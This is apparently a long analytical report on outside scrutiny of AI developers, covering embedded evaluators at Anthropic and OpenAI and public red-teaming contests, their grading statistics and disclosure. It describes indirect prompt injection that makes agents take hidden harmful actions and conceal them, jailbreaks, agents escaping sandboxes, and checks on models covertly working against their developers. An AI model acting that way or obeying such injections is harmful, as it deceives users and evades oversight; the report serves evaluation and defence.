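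4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators, whose funding is secure enough to survive a harsh report.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including the same data, tools and offices, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. The exceptions protect customers' and other outsiders' data.

The right to go to the board may be the most useful part, though it is easy to overlook. If managers fail to act on a finding, an evaluator can take it to the board, which has the power to act, without first having to win an argument about trade secrets.

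The weakest part is the permission to redact intellectual property. Almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as a trade secret, including the facts that make a model dangerous. The letter limits how long redacting can take but does not require redactions to expire. An expiry date would help, because a secret about last year's model is worth much less to a competitor.

### The negotiations over editorial control

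Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said both companies were asking for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

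The companies were afraid that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. According to one source, the measures discussed included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An employee in the room would make it harder for other staff to speak freely. The restriction on working at two companies is more reasonable if it applies to individuals and not to whole organisations, since so few organisations can do this work.

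Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

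These replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports, and a company that can redact whatever it considers confidential does not need to approve the full text. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. However, one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and the agreement Anthropic announced a week later was much more generous.

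The White House accord, which the companies had signed in late September, helped neither side because it calls for independent evaluation without specifying how to conduct it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. As Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator:

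| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly equal to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic pays Faculty, an Accenture business, to evaluate its models, but the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled in October.

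If evaluators earn more freedom in tiers, the developer has time to check that they can keep a secret. But evaluators in the first tier also have a reason to avoid offending the company, since it decides whether they move up. An outside body could remove much of this temptation by deciding promotions itself, or Anthropic could publish what an evaluator has to do to move up and by when.

METR's team has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The team cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

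Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic leaves out the architecture because METR may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details that really matter to a risk, after an internal review. The embedded team's work is also kept separate within METR, and even METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic can't see it. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means few colleagues can check the team's reasoning before it publishes.

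Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

METR had already done something similar from outside. For its review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and judged, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. But a rule about redactions applies only to text that was in the report to begin with. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a report that had no specific redactions to judge. That report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey but only summarised them, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was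 right to leave out the rest. Embedded evaluators should be able to complain publicly about evidence left out of a report, as well as about redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI let evaluators into the company before it made any formal promise to do so. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that watches OpenAI's own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the company gave the two researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently.

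On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement at length and thinks all four are good choices:

| Evaluator | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Code, data and model versions that bear on four agreed claims |
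| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the insides of models during training, to monitor and debug them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

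METR sets its own priorities within its assessment, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to call an independent evaluation. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that helps debug a training run is in a poor position to judge the result afterwards, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer and may be among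 the first times outsiders have used white-box methods on a closed model.

Apollo's agreement is the best one to set beside METR's at Anthropic, because each puts six people inside a developer:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date in the press reports | Four months |
| Access | Office, company computers and internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Relevant code, datasets, training results and model versions |
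| Exclusions | Customers' data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and anything OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo may suggest others |
| Use of what staff say | No separate restriction in the press reports | Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof |
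| Veto | None | None over Apollo's conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how this affects its report |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or redact findings just because they are unfavourable. That is an important promise, but Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept it. A document that embarrasses OpenAI may also contain a trade secret, and OpenAI could truthfully cite the trade secret as its reason for withholding the document.

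The rule on what staff say has a similar problem. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report that the company declined to make a statement and that this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said. Asking for confirmation is sensible, because a company should have a chance to correct a mistaken employee. But it would be fairer to give OpenAI ten working days to produce evidence against the claim, and to let Apollo publish the claim and the reply if it still believes the engineer.

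### OpenAI's September promise

Altman promised "employee-like access", but the November terms give considerably less. Von Arx said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule will discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from.

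OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators examine, or set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The objection to different terms is the weaker one, because the four evaluators have different jobs and may need different things. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible evaluators in. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's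 promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

Mowshowitz is right on both points. OpenAI has improved on its summer terms by letting Apollo tell readers when redactions have weakened its report. But Apollo still needs permission to talk to most employees and cannot read their messages, so it does not have an employee's ordinary access. Anthropic's terms come much closer to the promise, although the ban on seeing model architecture falls short of the letter's fifth condition.

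The dispute became more bitter after OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When the November terms came out, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

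The NPR report on Boise State Public Radio includes OpenAI's defence of the evaluator programme but no explanation from the company for the dismissals, so it does not establish that the three lost their jobs because of their views on evaluators. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could still do damage, because an employee who saw the evaluators' main contact dismissed may hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

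### What six people can cover

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Global Security Mag published comments from several security specialists. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators post inside large banks. Krell replied that bank examiners have bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expected METR's people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

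The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the AI agents the team used to read most of the transcripts often produced analyses that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A larger team could have read more of the transcripts itself.

Nuclear plants also have small resident teams. About two inspectors at each plant check a sample of the work, and the NRC sends specialists when a subject needs them. A small AI team could do the same if it picked some of its records at random. Suppose a developer has 10,000 incident records, and 100 of them show staff ignoring an alarm. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only 5 records show it, the chance drops to 14%. Six people can therefore find out whether a bad practice is common but could easily miss a single disastrous decision.

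Their reports should list the teams, training runs and types of record that nobody examined. Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable, and this would be a good term for the next agreement.

### Friendship and dependence

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may come to adopt the staff's point of view. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. He reported in 2009 that the supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and one of the people he interviewed said that capture had set in within three weeks.

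Three weeks is much less than the NRC's seven-year limit, so limiting the length of postings will not solve the problem alone. Apollo's four months at OpenAI may be too short for its staff to learn how the company works, but long enough to form friendships. An evaluator could rotate its staff one at a time, perhaps after 18 months each, so that someone who knows the company is always there. It should also have someone with clearance who has never worked on site read each draft and question wording that seems too mild. METR would need to let that person through its internal information barrier.

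AI evaluators have another reason to be lenient, because the developer can withdraw their access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Developers can also weaken an evaluation by providing data late or incompletely. METR and Redwood originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI may simply have struggled to collect the data, but if the researchers had left after two days, they would have based their report on less complete evidence.

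Evaluators have not gained much bargaining power from their own standards. Transluce's chief executive and two of his colleagues signed the September letter in a personal capacity, which called for evaluators to have the same access as a highly privileged employee. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement under which OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can see. Limited access may well be better than none, and Transluce can do useful work with it. But if every evaluator accepts limited access for that reason, developers will not have to meet the letter's conditions.

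Legislation would help most, because it could give evaluators a right of entry like the NRC's. Until then, an agreement can at least make it embarrassing to push an evaluator out:

- The evaluator publishes the terms before starting, including the planned end date.
- The developer gives 60 days' notice, with a written reason, if it wants to end the access early. The evaluator may publish the reason.
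- Every three months the evaluator publishes the number of requests for records or interviews that the developer granted, delayed and refused.
- Any employee may talk to the evaluator in private, and the evaluator does not tell the developer who did.
- The evaluator can take an urgent concern directly to the board.

Figures on how many access requests a developer receives and refuses would be useful even if the details had to stay secret. If a developer refused 2 of 200 requests in the spring and 60 of 200 in the summer, readers would know that something had changed.

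### Why open testing is still necessary

The September letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside access, not a replacement for it. One danger is that developers will treat it as a replacement anyway, because six people under a confidentiality agreement are much easier for them to accept than thousands of outsiders.

Embedded evaluators have so far concentrated on a few subjects. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, and SecureBio's work for Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons. None of these evaluators is assigned to test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Spanish. Public testers can do that with an ordinary account, and they know about languages, jobs and places that no team of six will know. They can also publish their exact prompts so anyone who doubts the result can try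 them, whereas readers of an embedded evaluator's report often have to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence they will never see.

The two kinds of testing work well together. Suppose public testers find that HealthChat gives wrong doses when a patient uploads a blurred photograph of a label. An embedded evaluator could find out whether the developer already knew, how many patients had received such an answer, and whether the fix worked for all blurred photographs or only for those in the testers' report. The evaluator could also confirm that the developer had given the public testers the same model as its customers. An evaluator who finds a weakness in the training records could, in turn, pass a harmless version of it to the organiser of a public exercise, to see how easily ordinary people run into it.

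Developers should therefore keep giving access to outsiders who are not embedded in the company, including uninvited researchers who may still face legal threats. If an organiser asks for a helpful-only model or a longer testing period, it should not let the developer refuse because an embedded team is already there.

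## Running the exercise and grading the results

Indirect Prompt Injection Black, the newest large exercise open to the public, began in October 2026. The security company Gray Swan hosted it on the Arena, its website where people compete for money by trying to make AI models break their rules. The contest offered $300,000 for attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act for a user by browsing the web or running code. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will encounter while working, such as a forum post.

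*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the prize money came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection also entered its own model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as larger and more realistic than any before it, but a sponsor with a model in the contest could be expected to describe it favorably.

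The organiser of a public red-teaming contest has to get skilled people to try hard and then decide which of their claimed successes are real. A developer can influence the result at either stage.

### Six exercises from 2023 to 2025

| Exercise | Testers | Format | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, late 2025 | 464 people, open entry | Three weeks online | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
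| Gray Swan and AI Security Institute agent contest, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 people, open entry | Four weeks online | 22 models in 44 scenarios |
| Singapore's multilingual challenge, late 2024 | People across nine countries | In person and online | Language models, for cultural bias |
| CAMLIS, October 2024 | Two teams of top scorers from NIST's ARIA pilot | In person at a three-day security conference | Office software from four companies |
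| DEF CON 32, August 2024 | 495 visitors to a hacker conference | Two days in person | One model and its filter |
| DEF CON 31, August 2023 | About 2,200 visitors to the same conference | 50-minute turns in person | Eight models |

DEF CON 31 drew the most testers and gave each of them the least time. They did not know whose model they were attacking. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, reported more than 17,000 conversations in its transparency report, or about eight per person. If each person had one session, each conversation lasted roughly six minutes, which is enough for a quick trick but rarely enough to steer a model into a bad answer over 40 messages.

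The CAMLIS organisers used the public ARIA pilot as a qualifying round, inviting people from among its 30 best performers to look for six kinds of harm from a NIST list of risks. The testers also judged whether the list was useful for red-teaming. Kennedy and colleagues call the results scientifically significant but give no figures. They also don't name the US government body that helped to run the event, so readers can't assess its independence.

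Humane Intelligence ran the Singapore challenge with the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Testers looked for bias in their own languages and cultures. Kennedy and colleagues report that the Singapore government is using the data to build new tests.

Contests with AI agents need some rules that chatbot contests do not. Gray Swan puts the agents in simulated environments, tries to break out of the environments itself, and watches for signs that an agent has escaped. Under the Arena's rules, a person must direct every agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent doing something it shouldn't. The company also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards.

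### One contest, several success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the late 2025 contest, which had $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job for a user, and the tester controlled one piece of text the agent would read. The tester had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user.

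Grading was automated. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Most scenarios used both, but seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates depend heavily on whether the organiser divides by attempts or submissions, because testers could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it for grading. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

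Testers beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%), although only 0.5% of attacks worked. Both figures are accurate, but a developer would rather quote the lower one, so the organiser should decide before the contest which figures to publish and then publish all of them.

The agent contest earlier in 2025 used yet another measure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, a rate of about 3.4%. Its headline rate of 12.7% uses user sessions as the denominator. Direct attacks, typed into the chat, worked in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. Every model eventually broke every type of rule the contest covered. Most of the difference between the 12.7% and the later contest's 3.2% comes from the way each contest counted, so the two rates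 don't show that agents became four times safer within a year.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their attack success rates do not measure security in real use. They asked developers to turn off any separate filters, and the testers could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which a real attacker usually can't. The researchers also graded each attack on a single run, and many successful attacks failed when rerun on the same model.

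They conclude that their results are an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. That is too strong, because it assumes that nobody could attack better than the contestants. OpenAI later built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tried it on a copy of the contest. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in a small share of the same set. This is OpenAI's claim about its own tool, but even a much lower figure would show that the contestants had missed many attacks.

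### When the developer is the judge

At DEF CON 32, the developer helped grade attacks on its own model. Testers attacked OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, the filter that protected it. They filed 200 written reports, each arguing that the system had failed to perform as its documentation claimed. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, decided which reports to pay for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel made these decisions, and much of the paper is the panel's account of its own work.

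The panel asked whether each reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. It sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the tester had produced a single example of an already known kind of failure and the panel wanted proof of a systematic weakness.

This is a sensible distinction, because any language model will occasionally say something bad. But the panel was still working out the rules while people were competing. On the first day it introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Testers then sent in so many jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that by the evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was annoyed first when his single examples were rejected and then by the new restriction, but he adapted and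 won $2,350 of the $7,400 the event paid out.

Another tester noticed that the documentation seemed to promise that OLMo could give legal advice. He showed that it readily did so and sometimes made things up. The panel accepted the report and changed the documentation to say that the model was not for legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues think this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since few people who ask a chatbot about their landlord will have read its documentation. The change also shows the danger of letting a developer grade the reports. If a flaw is defined as a breach of the developer's stated policy, a developer that controls both the policy and the grades can remove a flaw by editing the policy. An organiser should save a copy of the documentation when the exercise opens and grade every report against that copy.

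Nothing in the paper suggests that the panel cheated anyone. Volunteers took the testers' side and helped them improve rejected reports. The panel also gave a lot of individual advice, without which the engineer would probably have won less. Its inside knowledge helped it find a problem while reading reports that an outside grader might never have discovered. The event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than intended because, when it detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer outright.

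The developer's staff should be available to explain how the system works, but someone else should decide whether to accept each report. An employee who accepts a report creates work for colleagues and bad publicity for the employer, so even an honest employee may lean towards rejecting borderline cases.

Independent graders also need the complete record. The DEF CON 32 system logged every prompt and answer, so testers could not show the panel five failures and hide 95 successes. The panel checked some reports against the log and found that the data did not support the testers' arguments.

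### Measuring disagreement between graders

Some outputs are easy to grade. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account. But whether a joke about a religious figure is harmful depends on who hears it, and the DEF CON 32 panel found that a picture could be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Graders for this kind of harm should come from the group the output concerns. For example, Thai speakers should grade insults in Thai.

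Organisers can measure how often graders agree by having two of them grade the same answers separately. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the first grader calls 20 violations and the second calls 25, with 15 answers on both lists. Both also call 70 answers harmless, so they agree on 85 of the 100.

That sounds better than it is. Most of the answers are harmless, so two people who marked them at random in the same proportions would also agree often. They would both say "violation" in 20% × 25% = 5% of cases and both say "harmless" in 80% × 75% = 60%, which makes 65% agreement by luck. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

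(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The organiser should also give the plainer counts, which are 30 answers where at least one grader saw a violation and only 15 where both did. If the graders disagree this often on insults but almost never on leaked telephone numbers, the organiser should report the two results separately. Averaging them would hide that the rule on insults is unclear.

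A large contest has to rely mostly on automatic judges, because nobody can read 1.8 million attempts. These judges also make mistakes, and false alarms matter most when a model is very robust. If 50 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, a judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failures will report 45 real successes and about 100 false ones. The published rate would be nearly three times the true rate. Dziemian and colleagues were partly protected from this because, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if both the program and the language model passed it. They took the language model's pass mark of 7 from earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. An organiser can check an automatic judge by having people regrade a random sample of its passes and failures, plus extra cases close to the pass mark.

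### How appeals work

In the 2025 agent contest, an automatic judge gave the first verdict, and testers could appeal to human experts. On its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page, Gray Swan promised impartial judges from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The UK institute had helped pay for the prizes, and its staff helped write the paper. But it does not sell a model, so it had much less to gain from a particular verdict than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which also sponsored the contest.

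Appeals by testers correct only one kind of mistake. A tester who loses a prize because of a wrong verdict will complain, but one who wins a prize by mistake will probably keep quiet. Unless somebody also checks the accepted attacks, appeals will push the reported success rate upwards. An appeals procedure that treats both sides fairly might look like this:

1. Before the exercise opens, the organiser publishes the rules with examples of a clear violation, a clear pass and a borderline case for each harm.
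2. Two graders with no ties to the developer read each disputed output. They don't know which model produced it, who the tester was or what the other grader decided.
3. If they disagree, a third grader decides, and the organiser keeps a record of the split.
4. The developer may submit facts in writing, such as a filter that was wrongly set up. It has no vote.
5. The tester or the developer may appeal once, within a week, to someone who has not seen the case. That person gives a written reason.
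6. The final report states how many appeals each side made and how many verdicts changed.

An organiser that discovers a bad rule halfway through, as the DEF CON 32 panel did, can change it for new entries but should judge earlier ones by the rule in force when testers submitted them. Gray Swan's terms for a small contest at DEF CON the following year reserved the right to change rules or prizes before the contest opened, which is a reasonable point to stop making changes.

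### What sponsors can influence

Anthropic proposed the late 2025 prompt injection contest and made suggestions about its design, and its model came first. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. Several of the developers Gray Swan ranked also pay it to test their models. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's two senior authors, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Favouritism in the grading would still have been difficult. The website gave the models different false names for each tester, so testers could not agree to go easy on one. In most scenarios a program had to confirm the harmful action. The AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) commented on the scoring and were to receive the competition data, so a false ranking would have been risky. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*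 that it also contributed to the method of analysis.

The sponsors had more influence over the subject of the contest. A company that has worked hard on prompt injection has good reason to propose a contest about it. The company can win fairly and still give a flattering impression of how safe its models are in general. Sponsors could reduce this problem by letting the organiser choose the subject from proposals by people outside the industry.

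Hiding the models' names also has limits, since experienced testers may recognise a model by its writing style, and the method doesn't apply to an exercise with only one model, such as DEF CON 32. It is still worth doing because testers might otherwise all target the most famous model. In the late 2025 contest, most models attracted between 130 and 160 testers each, which makes the comparison much fairer.

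### Prizes, skill and time

Most testers won little in Gray Swan's two 2025 contests. Divided equally, the prizes in each would have come to about $86 per tester. Gray Swan's general policy, according to its *def con 33* page, is to pay out only when someone's winnings exceed $100 and to carry smaller sums over to later contests. A casual tester who finds one good attack may therefore get nothing for now, while a regular can build up a balance.

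How an organiser divides the prize money affects what testers look for. If it pays for each success, testers will repeat an easy attack with small changes, as they did for the $50 prizes at DEF CON 32. If it pays only the first person to break each model, testers have little reason to show how widely an attack works. The agent contest split its $171,800 among prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for first breaks. An organiser that wants rare or serious flaws should set aside a prize for them.

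A few skilled people can also greatly affect the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked on several models and scenarios with only small changes. Four of the families each came from a single person. If those four people had not taken part, every model might have looked safer.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the supply of capable testers is shrinking because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises and certificates to attract new people, and it says a student without a technical background can still become competent.

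A falling success rate might mean the models have improved or the testers have got worse. An organiser could tell which by including one old, unchanged model in every contest. If testers break the old model as often as before but break the new ones less often, the new models are probably more robust.

Time limits matter just as much. In the late 2025 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that testers were running out of ideas. Testers might well have found twice as many successful attacks in six weeks as in three. The total number of flaws found therefore depends as much on the length of a contest as on the models in it. Late entries also distort comparisons. Zou and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 joined the agent contest near the end, which may have raised its measured failure rate, presumably because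 testers had had more practice by then.

### What 300 failed attempts can prove

Even when every attempt by testers fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts to get HealthChat to reveal another patient's data, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, each attempt would have a 99% chance of failing, and the chance that all 300 failed would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the rate were higher than 1%, that chance would be even lower.

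Statisticians express this by saying that the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. There is a simple shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of failed attempts:

3 / 300 = 0.01, or 1%

The team can report that attempts of this kind probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but not that the attack is impossible. For a service that faces 100,000 such attempts a year, a rate below 1% could still mean up to 1,000 leaks.

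The upper bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team had ten ideas and reworded each one 30 times, the 300 attempts might be equivalent to little more than ten independent ones. After ten failed attempts and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. This is a good reason to report the number of different ideas as well as the number of prompts.

The phrase "of this kind" matters most. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, provides an example, though it tested four models with its own tools rather than in a public exercise. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes testing each model with 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from more than 60 published techniques, and 500 more that experts guided. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than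 three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the random attacks, the upper bound is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. If the program kept assembling attacks from the same list, probably fewer than 3 in 1,000 would be universal jailbreaks for either model. The bound does not cover unpublished techniques, attacks that work on half the requests, or expert attackers. On Grok 4.5, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks, and the expert-guided attacks brought the total to 448. The expert attempts were not random draws, so dividing 3 by 500 would give a number with no clear meaning.

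A low average success rate can also be misleading if attackers share what works. For example, only one idea in a thousand might defeat a model, but if that idea works every time, everyone who copies it will succeed once somebody posts it online.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When testers find flaws, an organiser can estimate how many remain by using two teams. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

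Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in HealthChat and team B, working separately, finds 30. Twelve flaws are on both lists. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, then its 30 flaws are 30% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. Even if all the assumptions hold, the true total could easily be from about 65 to 130.

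The assumption that fails most often is that the two teams search independently. Suppose HealthChat does have 100 flaws, and that 60 are weaknesses that a security engineer might notice, while 40 are medical errors that only a doctor or nurse would spot. Both teams consist of security engineers. They are then both searching among the same 60 flaws, and if team A finds 40 and team B finds 30, they can expect to share about 20:

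40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different flaws, and the organiser uses the overlap between their findings to estimate how many are left, announcing that about 10 remain. In fact 50 remain, including 40 medical errors that the estimate missed. Similar people find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

A shared scope has the same effect. If both teams test only in English, neither will find a flaw that appears only in Spanish, and the calculation will leave it out. Both teams will also find the flaws that are much easier to find than others, which increases the overlap and makes the total look too small. In an open contest, testers may swap ideas in a chat room, so the organiser can't treat two groups of contestants as separate teams.

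The estimate can also come out too high if the two lists hardly overlap. This happens when the organiser tells team B to avoid the areas team A has covered, or when graders treat two versions of one flaw as different flaws. Someone who does not know which team wrote which report should therefore match the lists, using a written rule for what counts as the same flaw.

Because most red-teamers are so alike, the organiser should usually present the result as a minimum and state who was on each team. It can then test the estimate by bringing in a third, quite different team. If five nurses spend a week with HealthChat and most of the flaws they find are new, the estimate of 10 remaining flaws was wrong.

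## Reporting flaws to those who can fix them

Testers who have found a flaw have to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. Most people in computer security now tell the software's maker first and wait a fixed time before telling others. Testers of AI models have begun to copy this practice. But they often can't say when a flaw is fixed, and the company they are trying to help may suspend their accounts or sue them.

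### From secrecy to deadlines

Someone who found a security flaw in the 1990s had two unattractive choices. Telling only the software's maker kept the flaw from criminals, but the maker could then delay the fix as long as it liked. Publishing the full details immediately forced the maker to hurry, but criminals learned of the flaw on the same day as users.

Google (2010) set out the arguments for private reporting and for "full disclosure". Supporters of private reporting said users were safer if a flaw was fixed before its details were published. Supporters of full disclosure replied that criminals might already be using the flaw, so users needed to know at once. Google saw no consensus on which was safer.

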